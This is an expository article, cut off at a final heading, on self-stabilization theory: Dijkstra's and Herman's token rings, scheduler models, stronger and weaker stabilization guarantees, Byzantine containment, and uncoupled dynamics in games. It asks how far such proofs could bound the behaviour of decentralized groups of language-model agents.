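# Can self-stabilization guarantees bound the behaviour of decentralized multi-agent AI systems?

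## What self-stabilization means, and why it is raised for groups of AI agents

A distributed system is self-stabilizing if, from any starting state, it reaches correct behaviour in finite time and then keeps to it. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in the early 1970s, using a few small machines arranged in a ring. Hardly anyone followed it up until Leslie Lamport praised it at a conference in 1983. It has since become a standard topic in the theory of fault tolerance, and some network protocols are self-stabilizing. The idea now comes up for groups of AI agents because they too have to work together, often without a common supervisor, and get into states that nobody planned. Whether a proof of self-stabilization could limit what such a group does depends on what the proof establishes and what kind of system it covers.

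A distributed system consists of several machines or programs that work together by exchanging messages or reading one another's variables. According to *Self-stabilizing Algorithms* (Tixeuil, 2009), such systems are difficult because each machine holds only a fraction of the information and the machines run at different speeds. Two runs of the same system can therefore differ even if they start alike. A system's configuration is its entire state at one moment, including the memory of every machine and, as Gärtner specifies in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, the messages still in transit. In general, no single machine has access to the whole configuration.

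Proofs about these systems need a model of which machines act when, called a scheduler or, often, a daemon. A central scheduler lets one machine act at a time, a synchronous scheduler makes all of them act together, and a distributed scheduler may pick any subset. Theorists tend to treat the scheduler as an opponent, because the proof has to hold for every order of action it permits, including the worst.

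They also need a model of what goes wrong. Self-stabilization concerns transient faults, which corrupt the state and then stop, leaving the program intact. For example, a disturbance might overwrite some memory, or a message might disappear. After a Byzantine fault, a participant may behave arbitrarily and indefinitely. *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, states that the program code and the hardware must survive unchanged, and raises the problem of a single flipped bit that makes a machine stop running the algorithm.

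With these terms the definition is short. A designer first picks out the legitimate set, the configurations from which the system behaves as specified. The system is self-stabilizing if it then meets two conditions:

- Closure: correct steps taken from a legitimate configuration lead only to legitimate configurations.
- Convergence: every execution, from any configuration, reaches the legitimate set in finite time.

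Gouda uses this pair of conditions in *The Theory of Weak Stabilization*, and Johnen and Rabie (2026) still use a similar pair in *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model*, where every execution from a legitimate configuration must satisfy the specification. Closure and convergence are each of little use alone. A system with only closure can stay in an illegitimate configuration forever, and Dijkstra (1974) remarked in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* that the distributed designs he knew usually did. A system with only convergence could reach a legitimate configuration and then move to an illegitimate one.

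The strength of the guarantee depends on which configurations the designer declares legitimate. If all of them are legitimate, every system qualifies as self-stabilizing, a case Dijkstra set aside as trivial. He also added requirements that later definitions mostly drop: in every legitimate configuration, at least one machine must be able to move; every possible kind of move must occur in at least one legitimate configuration; and the system must be able to get from any legitimate configuration to any other. Without these requirements, a system that settles into letting one machine work while the others wait forever could satisfy the definition.

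Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda extended the definition beyond the ring in a 1993 paper, *Closure and Convergence*, which made the two conditions a foundation for fault tolerance in general. Gärtner describes a scheme of this kind. Let P be the legitimate set, F a class of faults, and T the "fault span", a limit on how far those faults can push the system. P must lie inside T, neither the program nor the faults may lead out of T, and from anywhere in T the program must eventually return to P once the faults stop. Gärtner's example is a program whose only variable, x, alternates between 1 and 2. The only fault considered sets x to 0, and an extra rule changes 0 to 1. Here P contains the values 1 and 2, and T contains 0, 1 and 2. If something set x to 7, the guarantee would no longer apply, because 7 is outside T. Self-stabilization is the extreme case in which T contains every configuration.

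### Dijkstra's ring

It was not obvious that anything interesting could meet so strong a condition. Dijkstra (1973) studied mutual exclusion, which means ensuring that only one machine at a time has the right to do a certain thing, on a ring where each machine can see only its two neighbours. *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* describes how he wavered for months between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed.

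The solution uses N+1 machines, numbered from 0 to N. Each holds a whole number between 0 and K−1, where K is larger than N. Write x[i] for the number that machine i holds. Machine 0 has a rule of its own:

if x[0] = x[N], then x[0] becomes x[0] + 1 modulo K

"Modulo K" means that the count goes back to 0 after K−1. All the other machines share one rule, which makes them copy the neighbour on their left:

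if x[i] ≠ x[i−1], then x[i] becomes x[i−1]

Dijkstra calls a machine "privileged" when its condition holds and it may therefore move. A configuration is legitimate when exactly one machine is privileged. One can picture the privilege as a token travelling round the ring, although it is only a relation between the numbers held by two neighbouring machines.

For example, with K = 4, a fault might leave machines 0 to 3 holding the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 1. Machine 0 cannot move because its number differs from machine 3's. Each of the other three machines has a different number from its left neighbour, so all three are privileged and the configuration is illegitimate. One possible run goes as follows.

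| Move | Configuration afterwards | Privileged machines |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2,0,3,1) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 1 copies 2 | (2,2,3,1) | 2 and 3 |
| Machine 2 copies 2 | (2,2,2,1) | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 2 | (2,2,2,2) | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | (3,2,2,2) | 1 |
| Machine 1 copies 3 | (3,3,2,2) | 2 |

Two moves are enough to bring the ring into the legitimate set, and from then on a single privilege circulates. If the scheduler had instead picked machine 3, then machine 2, then machine 3 again, the ring would have passed through (2,0,3,3) and (2,0,0,3) to (2,0,0,0), with two, two and one privileged machines respectively. Machine 1 reads its own 0 and the 2 on its left in both the illegitimate state (2,0,3,1) and the legitimate state (2,0,0,0), so it cannot tell them apart. The ring recovers without any machine detecting that the state was illegitimate.

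Dijkstra's 1974 paper does not include a proof that this works from every start and under every order of moves. He wrote that appreciating it was an exercise for the reader. The 1973 note contains a proof, and the institute's lecture notes have a shorter version. The argument has four steps.

At least one machine is always privileged. If none of machines 1 to N is privileged, each holds the same number as its left neighbour, so x[0] equals x[N] and machine 0 is privileged.

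The number of privileged machines never rises. A machine that moves loses its own privilege, and its new number affects only its right-hand neighbour, which may gain a privilege. This gives closure, because when there is only one privilege, a move passes it to that neighbour and the total stays at one.

Machine 0 always gets to move again, whichever machines the scheduler picks. The proof gives each of the other machines a weight, N for machine 1, N−1 for machine 2 and so on down to 1 for machine N, and adds up the weights of those that are privileged. Each move by one of these machines either shifts a privilege one place to the right or destroys it, so the sum falls by at least 1. The sum can never exceed N(N+1)/2, which is six in a ring of four, so in that ring the others can make at most six moves in a row before only machine 0 can move.

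Finally, machine 0 takes a number that no other machine holds. Such a number exists because the other N machines hold at most N different numbers, and there are more than N to choose from. Those machines only copy, so the missing number cannot appear until machine 0 reaches it, which it must do as it keeps adding 1. Machine 0 then waits until machine N holds the same number. The number can reach machine N only by being copied through machines 1, 2, 3 and the rest in turn, replacing whatever they held before. When it arrives, all the numbers are equal and only machine 0 is privileged. The run in the table begins at this last stage, with machine 0 holding 2, the number that machines 1 to 3 lack. If the fault had left (1,0,3,1), all four machines would have been privileged, and a single move by machine 0 would have produced the table's first line.

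The proof depends on details that look minor, such as the size of K. Dijkstra's 1973 argument needs K to be at least N if one machine moves at a time. If four machines use only the numbers 0 and 1, start from (0,1,0,1), and move in the order 3, 2, 1, 0 forever, exactly three machines are privileged after every move, even though each machine gets its fair share of turns. Gouda uses this two-valued ring to distinguish stabilization from a weaker property, which requires only that some execution from each configuration reaches the legitimate set.

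The other detail is that one machine must follow a different rule from the rest. Dijkstra called the discovery that the machines could not all be identical the crucial one. Suppose that all four machines followed the same rule, and that machines 0 and 2 started in one state and machines 1 and 3 in another. Machines 0 and 2 then have neighbours in the same states, so if the scheduler calls one and then the other, both make the same change and the symmetry returns. The same is true of machines 1 and 3. Whenever one machine is privileged, the machine opposite it is too, so the ring can never settle into having a single privilege.

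### From machines to language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes, such as running a search, changing a file or sending a message, and adds the results to what it reads next. The instructions, history, messages and tool results that the model reads before it acts make up its context.

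Such an agent is usually also a learning agent, meaning that its rule for choosing actions changes with experience. Training changes this rule by adjusting the model's parameters. The agent's behaviour can also change as its context grows, even if the parameters stay fixed. For example, an agent that has read another agent's mistaken report may treat a request differently than it did an hour earlier.

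A group of agents is decentralized if no single agent or program sees the whole configuration and decides every action. For example, a few dozen agents might write software together, taking tasks from a shared list, editing shared files and leaving one another notes. The configuration comprises all their contexts, the list, the files, the notes and any messages in transit. If one agent crashes halfway through a task, the list still shows it as the owner, so no other agent takes the task. When the crashed agent restarts, it might read an old note and redo work that another agent has finished in the meantime. Two agents might also each have a record that gives them sole control of the same file, which corresponds to the ring with two privileges. A designer could define a configuration as legitimate if every file has at most one owner and every claimed task belongs to an agent that is still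 running, and then ask whether the group always returns to a legitimate configuration.

Self-stabilization is attractive for such a group partly because it needs no list of faults. The main alternative, which Tixeuil calls robust algorithms, relies on redundancy, such as running three copies of each component and taking the majority result. This hides faults from the user only if they are of a kind and number that the designer foresaw. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics notes that tolerating Byzantine faults requires fewer than a third of the machines to be faulty. A self-stabilizing algorithm can recover even if a transient fault hits every machine at once. Nobody can list in advance all the false notes, stale records and half-finished edits that a group of agents might produce, so a guarantee that holds from "any configuration" is useful.

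A system that starts from a known state can still end up in any configuration. Tixeuil cites a result showing that this can happen if machines can crash and restart, and messages can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order. An attacker might also put the system in such a state on purpose. Agents that restart with old notes and incomplete messages are close to this situation.

Self-stabilization also needs no central controller. A controller that followed every agent's context would have to read a great deal, and its failure could stop the whole group. In the ring, each machine reads one neighbour's number and follows a one-line rule. These "local rules of behaviour", as Dijkstra's *Self-stabilizing systems with distributed control* calls them, are enough to make the whole system converge. Someone who deploys many agents would like roughly this kind of convergence without central control.

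However, this hope rests on an analogy with Dijkstra's machines, and the analogy is weakest at the proof's strictest assumption, that faults can corrupt all of a machine's state but never its rules. In a learning agent, state and program are hard to separate, because a corrupted context can change the rule the agent would have used to recover.

### Three things a bound could limit

A proof can bound a system's behaviour by limiting which states the system ends in, how long it takes to get there, or how much harm it can do on the way. The same proof may limit one of these tightly and another loosely or not at all.

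A proof of self-stabilization guarantees that a system will reach the legitimate set, but the designer decides which states belong to that set. This is no difficulty for the ring, where having exactly one privileged machine is all that anyone wants. For agents that write software, a designer can easily specify and check that every file has at most one owner, but it is hard to specify or check that the program does what the customer needs. A group could therefore return reliably to satisfying the ownership rule while its files are full of mistakes.

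A system can also settle down and still keep changing. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics notes describe a town in which every citizen has an odd number of friends and each day adopts the party that most of those friends favoured the day before. The town provably settles into a pattern in which each citizen supports the same party every other day. The smallest such town has two citizens who are each other's only friend, and if they start with different parties, they swap every day forever. This counts as success only if the legitimate set has been defined to include the alternation.

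The definition requires only that the system recover in finite time, which could be a second or a century. The stabilization time is more useful because it gives the longest the system can take to reach the legitimate set, measured in steps or rounds. If all n machines in the ring act together in each round, the lecture notes prove that 3n rounds are enough, so a ring of four needs at most twelve. If the machines act one at a time, the proof above gives a cruder limit of 27 moves for the same ring. Machine 0 needs at most three moves to reach the missing number, and the other machines can make at most six moves in each of the four gaps before, between and after those three. Both limits assume that no new fault occurs during recovery. If faults occur more often than the system can recover from them, the convergence theorem still holds, but the system may never be in a legitimate configuration.

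A self-stabilizing program must also keep running after it recovers, unless only one output could ever be right, because a machine that has stopped cannot correct an output that a later fault has made wrong. To reduce the energy this uses, Johnen and Rabie have their machines sleep for most rounds, but the longer the machines sleep, the later they detect a fault. Language-model agents would face a similar trade-off, since every check that an agent itself makes requires another run of the model.

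Self-stabilization guarantees are weakest against harm that occurs before the system recovers. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, under which some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, under which some good thing eventually does. In Gärtner's example of a crossroads, the safety property is that two lights never show green together, and the liveness property is that a waiting car eventually gets across. A self-stabilizing system is guaranteed to return to safe behaviour, but it may violate the safety property in the meantime. Tixeuil therefore classes these algorithms as typically "non-masking", with behaviour that can be somewhat erratic until the system has stabilized. This is tolerable when routing messages in a network, because a few moments without service do no lasting damage, but in air traffic control, an example Tixeuil gives, it would make collisions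 possible.

The ring does place some limit on misconduct during recovery. The number of privileged machines never rises above what it was when the fault ceased, and the excess lasts for at most 27 moves. The proof does not cover what a machine does with its privilege. If the privilege is the right to edit a file, two agents that hold it at the same time may overwrite each other's work, which can be restored from a backup. If it is the right to make a payment or write to a customer, the group may, for example, pay twice before it recovers, and returning to the legitimate set does not bring back money that has left the system.

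## What the theorems guarantee for systems of fixed programs

Self-stabilization theorems assume a fixed program that faults cannot change. Under this assumption, theorists have worked out which systems converge, how fast, and under which schedulers. They have also proved that no program can achieve certain goals.

### Proving convergence

Most convergence proofs use a quantity that is never negative and drops by at least one with every step outside the legitimate set. Because it can drop only finitely many times, the system must reach the legitimate set after finitely many steps. One stage of the proof for Dijkstra's ring used the weighted sum in this way.

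Graph colouring is a simpler case. Each node in a network must have a different colour from all its neighbours. If no node has more than Δ neighbours, Δ+1 colours are enough, because a node that clashes with a neighbour can always switch to a colour that no neighbour is using. If neighbours never switch at the same time, each switch removes all of that node's clashes and creates no new ones, so the number of clashing pairs falls every time. No node has to switch more than once, because any neighbour that switches later will avoid its colour.

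*Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization* (Garu and Nguyen, 2026) uses the clashing pairs to calculate the rank of a configuration, which is the number of correct steps between it and the legitimate set. For example, three nodes in a row might all be white. If the middle node moves first, both clashes vanish and one step is enough. If an end node moves first, one clash remains and a second node has to move. The worst case is two steps, and the average over the five possible sequences of moves is 1.8.

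If a finite system converges whatever order the moves come in, its worst-case rank falls with every step, so a suitable quantity always exists. It is hard to find one that doesn't require listing every configuration. Even ten nodes that are all neighbours need ten colours, which gives ten billion configurations.

### Herman's ring

Dijkstra's ring needs one machine that follows a different rule from the others. Around 1990, Ted Herman found a ring in which every machine follows the same rule, but the machines have to make random choices.

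The ring has an odd number N of machines. Each machine holds one bit and can read the bit of its counterclockwise neighbour. If the two bits are equal, the machine has a token. At each step, all machines act at the same time. A machine with a token flips its bit with probability one half, and a machine without one keeps its bit. Flipping the bit passes the token to the clockwise neighbour. A machine that keeps its token and receives another in the same step loses both. The legitimate configurations are those with exactly one token.

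The tokens cannot all disappear. The bit changes an even number of times around the ring, because it must return to its starting value. Since N is odd, the number of neighbouring pairs with equal bits must be odd. Each such pair marks a token, so there is always at least one, and the only question is how long the surplus tokens take to meet.

In the smallest ring, three machines might all hold 0, which makes three tokens. At each step, the probability that either all of them flip or none does is 1/4, and in that case all three tokens remain. Otherwise two tokens vanish, so the expected wait until only one is left is 4/3 steps.

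For larger rings the proof again uses a falling quantity, but it only has to fall on average. In *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015) built this quantity from the gaps between neighbouring tokens. While more than one token remains, its expected value drops by at least 1 per step, so the expected time to stabilize cannot exceed the quantity's starting value. With three tokens at gaps a, b and c, the expected time is exactly 4abc/N, which is largest, at 4N²/27, when the gaps are equal.

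Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan had conjectured ten years earlier that no other start takes longer, however many tokens it has. This is surprising, because removing more tokens takes more collisions. An older quantity, a sum of products of three gaps, was not enough to prove the conjecture. With K tokens it falls by (K−1)/2 per step on average, which for five or more tokens is faster than the proof requires. Its starting value therefore overstates the time and gives a bound of about N²/6. Bruna and colleagues subtracted 24 times a similar sum of products of five gaps. The new quantity still falls fast enough, and its largest possible value is 4N²/27.

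For a ring of 11 machines the bound is 17.9 steps. Gaps have to be whole numbers, so the slowest three-token start has gaps of 4, 4 and 3 and takes 17.5 steps on average. Any single run may take longer, and no number of steps is certain to be enough, since the coin flips could keep coming out unfavourably. But because the bound holds from every configuration, the chance that the ring is still unsettled at least halves every 36 steps. After 360 steps it is below one in a thousand.

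### What a scheduler can undo

*A Taxonomy of Daemons in Self-Stabilization* (Dubois and Tixeuil, 2011) shows that the colouring program can fail when all nodes act at once, while Herman's ring can fail when they act one at a time. If all the nodes of a white network simultaneously take the first free colour, they all turn black, then all white again, and repeat this forever. The example for Herman's ring has five nodes and two tokens, which merge if they meet. The scheduler runs only the node holding the first token until a coin toss moves that token on, then does the same with the second. Both tokens have then moved one place and are as far apart as before. By repeating this, the scheduler can keep the tokens from ever merging, without having to predict the coin tosses.

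Dubois and Tixeuil sort schedulers by four properties:

- Distribution: how close together two machines can be and still act at the same time. The colouring program needs a scheduler that never picks two neighbours at once.
- Fairness: whether a machine that is able to act must eventually get a turn. Weak fairness promises this only to a machine that stays able to act without interruption, and strong fairness also to one that is able to act again and again.
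- Boundedness: how many times one machine may act between two turns of another.
- Enabledness: how many times the scheduler may pass over a machine that is able to act. If the answer is zero, the scheduler is synchronous.

One scheduler is more powerful than another if it permits every execution the other permits and some that the other does not. A proof that a program converges under one scheduler also holds under any less powerful scheduler, and a proof that convergence is impossible also holds under any more powerful one. A designer who does not know how a real system will order its actions should therefore prove convergence for the most powerful scheduler under which the program converges.

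Fairness is enough for many proofs that a system converges, but it does not limit how long convergence takes. Theorists often measure stabilization time in rounds, where a round lasts until every machine that could act at its start has either acted or become unable to. Weak fairness ensures that each round ends, but one machine may still act a million times while another waits, so a limit of ten rounds does not limit the number of steps. Limiting the steps requires a further assumption, such as a limit on enabledness, or a proof that counts moves directly.

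### Acting on old information

Many algorithms also assume that a machine reads all its neighbours' variables and updates its own in one indivisible step. In a real network, one machine writes a copy of its value and another reads that copy later, when the original value may have changed. *From State to Link-Register Model* (Cohen, Manoussakis and Pilard, 2026) gives three procedures for converting an algorithm written under this assumption into one that works with copies. In the converted algorithms, neighbouring machines take turns, and each carries out a step of the original algorithm only after checking that its copies are current.

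The proof still holds after the conversion, but the time bound gets worse. If no machine has more than Δ neighbours, simulating one move of the original algorithm takes a number of moves that grows with Δ². A corrupted start can also cause each machine to make one improper move, which acts as a new transient fault. For n machines and an algorithm that needs at most F moves, the converted version may have to simulate (n+1)F + n moves. With ten machines and F = 100, that is 1,110 simulated moves instead of 100.

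Replicated databases, which keep copies of the same data in several places, often skip such checks to answer quickly. Garu and Nguyen measure the damage from a stale read by comparing the rank before and after it. They expect faults to be worse at central nodes than at the edge, and worse near the legitimate set than far from it. To see the effect of position, suppose the row of three nodes is coloured white, black and white, which is legitimate. If the middle node acts on old copies that show both neighbours as black, it may turn white and clash with both, which raises the average rank from 0 to 1.8. An end node that makes the same kind of mistake causes one clash and raises the rank to 1. To predict the rank in networks too large to enumerate, Garu and Nguyen train a machine-learning model on small ones.

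### What no fixed program can do

The symmetry that makes a ring of identical machines fail also makes other tasks impossible. In *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007) consider four identical machines in a chain that have to elect a leader. If the two outer machines start in one state, the two inner machines start in another, and all four act together, each machine always makes the same change as its mirror image, so no machine can be the only leader. Strong fairness does not help, because every machine in this execution already acts whenever it can. Coin tosses help because mirror-image machines can get different results.

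A self-stabilizing algorithm never finishes, because a stopped machine cannot correct a wrong output. Even in "silent" algorithms, where no variable changes after convergence, machines must keep reading their neighbours' variables. Cohen and colleagues describe a more demanding case, in which a machine cannot reread what it has written for its neighbours. Because it cannot detect a corrupted entry, it must keep rewriting all its entries.

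Since any configuration is a possible start, a machine also cannot in general detect when convergence is complete. If it reports success whenever its memory is in a certain state, a fault can put its memory in that state while the rest of the system is in disorder, making the report false. Counting the steps since the last fault does not help, because the fault may have corrupted the counter. In a colouring, a node can check that its colour differs from its neighbours' colours, but not whether two neighbouring nodes elsewhere share a colour. Because machines cannot reliably detect convergence, they cannot be designed to hold back every dangerous action until the system has recovered.

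### Eventual correctness and permanent safety

A self-stabilizing system may violate a safety property before it recovers, because the basic theorem guarantees correct behaviour only from some point in an execution onward. An execution that makes a thousand wrong payments and then behaves correctly forever still satisfies this guarantee. As Delaët, Devismes and colleagues (2008) explain in *Snap-Stabilization in Message-Passing Systems*, an execution violates a safety property if any stretch of it contains the "bad thing", whatever happens later.

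Closure is a safety property, since a system that starts in a legitimate configuration and never suffers a fault stays legitimate. But any correct program has this property if it starts properly, and convergence adds nothing to it. Convergence matters only after a fault, when the system may be in any configuration. The fault may have left a machine one instruction away from making a payment, with every condition for the payment apparently met. The machine then pays before the rest of the program can intervene.

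A limit on stabilization time can limit the errors a system makes while recovering from a fault. If the system makes at most one payment per move, the limit of 27 moves for a ring of four means at most 27 wrong payments after a single fault. The total number of wrong payments is still unlimited, because the theorem does not limit the number of faults. For a randomized system such as Herman's ring, even the limit per fault holds only on average.

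Theorists have responded by adding guarantees to the definition of self-stabilization. At about the same time, other work relaxed the definition to get around the impossibility results.

### Weaker and stronger guarantees

Devismes and colleagues describe several ways to relax the definition. Probabilistic self-stabilization keeps closure but requires only that the system reach the legitimate set with probability 1, as Herman's ring does. Weak stabilization requires only that from every configuration at least one possible execution reaches the legitimate set. It assumes a helpful scheduler rather than an adversarial one, and the chain of four can elect a leader in this weaker sense. Devismes and colleagues also show how to turn a weakly stabilizing program into a probabilistically self-stabilizing one, provided the scheduler picks machines at random. Weak stabilization is therefore useful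 where nothing is working against the system.

Pseudo-stabilization requires every execution to eventually behave correctly and continue to do so, but the system may never reach a configuration that guarantees correct behaviour from then on. For example, a program might be able to make one mistake, with the timing determined by the scheduler. Every execution contains at most one mistake, so it is eventually correct, but until the mistake happens, it remains possible. Another variant, k-stabilization, guarantees recovery only from starting configurations that differ from a legitimate one in the memories of at most k machines.

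*Superstabilizing Protocols for Dynamic Distributed Systems* (Shlomi Dolev and Ted Herman, 1997) strengthens the definition of self-stabilization. A superstabilizing system is self-stabilizing and also satisfies a "passage predicate" while it adjusts to a limited change in the network, such as one machine joining or leaving. In a ring that passes a token, this predicate might allow a short time with no token but never two tokens at once. Fault containment is a related guarantee that the system recovers quickly from small faults, with little or no effect on machines far from the fault.

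Snap-stabilization removes the waiting time. A user or another program requests a task from a machine, such as entering a critical section, which is code that only one machine may run at a time. From any configuration, the machine starts the requested task in finite time, and every task it starts on request runs correctly.

Mikhail Nesterenko and Anish Arora introduced strict stabilization to handle Byzantine faults, which ordinary self-stabilization leaves out. Machines outside the containment radius of every Byzantine machine eventually behave correctly, and after that the Byzantine machines cannot disturb them.

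| Guarantee | Where the system ends up | How long it takes | Harm on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilization | In the legitimate set | Finite; many proofs give a figure | No limit except through the time |
| Probabilistic | In the legitimate set, with probability 1 | An average, or a time that few runs exceed | No certain limit |
| Weak | Possibly in the legitimate set | No limit | No limit |
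| Pseudo | Behaving correctly | No limit | No limit |
| Superstabilization | In the legitimate set | Short after one change to the network | The passage predicate holds during that change |
| Fault containment | In the legitimate set | Short after a small fault | A small fault has small effects |
| Snap-stabilization | Performing every request correctly | No waiting time for new requests | None in requested tasks; no limit on others |
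| Strict stabilization | Correct outside the containment radius | Finite | No limit at first; later only inside the radius |

### What the stronger guarantees cost

Superstabilization and fault containment give extra protection only when the system was legitimate before the fault and the fault was small. Otherwise, only the ordinary guarantee applies. Recent work has replaced this cutoff with a recovery time that grows with the size of the fault. In *Self-Stabilizing Fully Adaptive Maximal Matching*, Bitton, Emek and colleagues (2024) study a network whose nodes have to pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain. If faults or changes in the network hit k nodes of a legitimate configuration, the expected recovery time grows only with the logarithm of k, regardless of the size of the network. A fault that hits a million nodes therefore takes about twice as long to repair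 as one that hits a thousand.

In this algorithm, nodes find partners in phases of several steps, and a fault can leave neighbours at different steps indefinitely. To solve this without a common clock, each node waits a random time between phases, tossing a coin in every round to decide whether to begin again. Two neighbours that happen to begin together stay in step until the phase ends, and they communicate only while they are in step. This gives a tight limit on repair time, but it still does not limit what wrongly paired nodes do before the repair.

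Snap-stabilization comes closest to answering the objection about safety, but Delaët and colleagues point out that its guarantee does not cover tasks that nobody requested. A fault may leave several machines in the middle of the critical section, each running it as if it had permission, and a snap-stabilizing program cannot prevent this. It can only ensure that a machine that properly requests the section afterwards has it to itself. If the critical section sends money, payments that the fault triggered may still go out.

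Even this guarantee depends on how many messages the channels between machines can hold. Delaët and colleagues prove that with no limit on that number, snap-stabilization is impossible for almost all the classical problems of distributed computing. Take two machines, A and B, that must never be in the critical section together. In one correct execution, A receives certain messages from B and enters. In another, B receives certain messages from A and enters. A fault can fill the channels with exactly these two sets of messages. Each machine then receives the same messages as in its own correct execution, so both enter and are in the critical section together.

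If the designer knows how many messages a channel can hold, the program can require more exchanges than leftover messages could supply. Delaët and colleagues use this to build a protocol in which one machine broadcasts a message and waits for every other machine to acknowledge it. The protocol also partly gets around the problem that no machine knows when convergence is complete. A machine can send a new question and rely on the answers, because messages left over from before the question cannot make up a full set of replies. However, every machine in the system has to take part.

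How far the effects of a Byzantine fault spread depends on whether the machines can check the task locally. In the colouring program, a Byzantine node can change colour forever and make its neighbours change too. But each neighbour picks a colour that none of its own neighbours is using, so the disturbance stops there and the containment radius is one. In tree construction, every node has to point along a path to a single root, and a Byzantine node that claims to be the root can make nodes at any distance point towards it. Strict stabilization with a fixed radius is impossible for such tasks. *The Impact of Topology on Byzantine Containment in Stabilization* (2010) replaces the fixed radius with an area that depends on the shape of the network and the position of the Byzantine nodes, which makes containment possible for one family of tree problems.

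Dubois, Masuzawa and Tixeuil (2010), in *Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization*, instead limit how many times the Byzantine machines can disturb the rest, a property they call strong stabilization. Their program for building a tree around a known root confines lasting damage to the Byzantine machines, as long as the correct machines remain connected. With f Byzantine machines, at most Δ neighbours per machine, and at most d links between any two correct machines, the Byzantine machines can cause at most fΔ^d disruptions. For example, with one Byzantine machine, four neighbours and a distance of five, the limit is 1,024. The bound does not restrict when disruptions occur, so most of them may still follow a year without any.

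Even this guarantee is not always possible for a closely related task, in which the machines form a tree without a designated root and have to agree on one of its links as the root. A program can limit the disruptions by one Byzantine machine to Δ. With two, Dubois and colleagues prove that no deterministic program can keep the number finite while confining the damage to a small part of the tree. Two Byzantine machines at the ends of a chain can behave exactly as if the chain were one section of another chain three times as long. The longer chain can have only one root link, so in at least one section the middle machine has to change the direction in which it points. If the Byzantine machines imitate the surroundings of that section, the real middle machine changes direction too. They can repeat this every time the chain settles.

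## What the theorems say about agents that adapt to one another

The machines in the last section all follow a program written for a common goal. Adaptive agents instead choose their actions in response to one another, and each may have its own goal. Game theorists call such agents players and have long studied when their choices converge. Since about 2011, a few researchers have treated this as a self-stabilization question.

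### Two agents and two channels

Suppose two agents can communicate only if they are on the same one of two channels, and they start on different ones. If each switches to the other's channel at the same time, they will keep swapping forever. If each unsatisfied agent instead picks a channel at random, they match with probability one half in each round, so matching takes two rounds on average. If they move in turn, they match after one move, because the first to move joins the other.

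In all three cases, the legitimate states are those with both agents on channel 1 or both on channel 2. Each is a pure Nash equilibrium, a choice of one action per player from which no player gains by changing alone. Closure always holds, because an agent already on its partner's channel has no reason to move. Convergence depends on the rule and the scheduler. Switching to the best reply converges if one agent moves at a time but not if both move together, because of the same symmetry that prevents a ring of identical machines from stabilizing.

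A shared convention, such as "take the lower-numbered channel", would let the agents settle on one equilibrium immediately. But *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that to be sure of choosing the same equilibrium, players need the same ranking of how much each equilibrium stands out and the same way of breaking ties. If each agent numbers the channels starting from the one it is on, the convention leaves them on different channels.

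### How much memory the agents need

In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) asked how much players must remember to find an equilibrium from any starting point. All players act at the same time in every round and see everyone's actions. The dynamics are uncoupled, meaning that no player's behaviour depends on the other players' payoffs, so a player can tell whether it is satisfied but not whether the whole group is at an equilibrium.

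Each player uses a fixed rule to choose its next action based on the last few rounds of play, so those rounds are the configuration. The rule self-stabilizes on a game if, from every configuration, the players can reach a pure Nash equilibrium that they then never leave. If the rule involves random choices, they reach such an equilibrium with probability 1, because there are finitely many configurations. This is the probabilistic self-stabilization of the last section, with equilibria as the legitimate configurations.

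| Rule | Rounds remembered | Where it can always find a pure Nash equilibrium, if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 1 | Two-player games in which one player has only two actions |
| Randomized | 2 | All games |
| Deterministic | 1 | Not in all games of any given size |
| Deterministic | 2 | At least the games in which every player has four or more actions |
| Deterministic | 3 | All games |

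A player that remembers only one round must keep its current action when it is satisfied, because everyone else may be satisfied too. An unsatisfied player must change its action at least some of the time. The random rule from the channel example does both, and if it fails on some game of a given size, no other one-round rule succeeds on all games of that size.

A game with three players and two actions each shows how players can fail to reach an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has all three playing action 1, but player C is satisfied with action 2 whatever the others do. While C plays 2, A wants to match B's action and B wants to differ from A's, so one of them is always unsatisfied. If C starts on 2, it never switches, and A and B keep switching forever.

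A second round of memory solves this, as Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006). Under one such rule, a player keeps its action if it is satisfied and the last two rounds were identical, and otherwise picks at random. C now sees that A and B are still changing, so it picks at random too. Eventually all three happen to play 1 twice in a row, and they keep playing it from then on.

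Deterministic players cannot choose actions at random, so they must search systematically for an equilibrium. In the three-round rule of Jaggard and colleagues, the players go through the combinations of actions in an agreed order, repeating a combination to mark it for testing. When a combination has occurred twice in a row, each player plays its best reply to it. If no player changes its action, the combination is an equilibrium. Otherwise, the players see that a repeated combination was followed by a different one, and they move to the next combination in the order.

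In the channel example, the order might be 1-1, 1-2, 2-2, 2-1, where the first number is A's channel and the second is B's. If the agents have been on 1-2 for three rounds, both switch, which gives 2-1. This shows that 1-2 was not an equilibrium, so they move to the next entry in the order, 2-2. They repeat it, find that neither gains by switching, and stay.

These rules can be very slow. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. If only one is an equilibrium, the deterministic search may take about 3,000 rounds, and the two-round random rule takes roughly a million on average, because the agents must play the equilibrium twice in a row. With thirty agents there are over a billion combinations. The deterministic search may also have to try every other combination before it finds the equilibrium, including any that do serious harm.

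Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose that A still wants to share a channel but B now wants one to itself. Whichever channels they choose, one of them will want to switch. The players in such a game cannot stabilize in this sense, however much they remember.

### When agents act at different times

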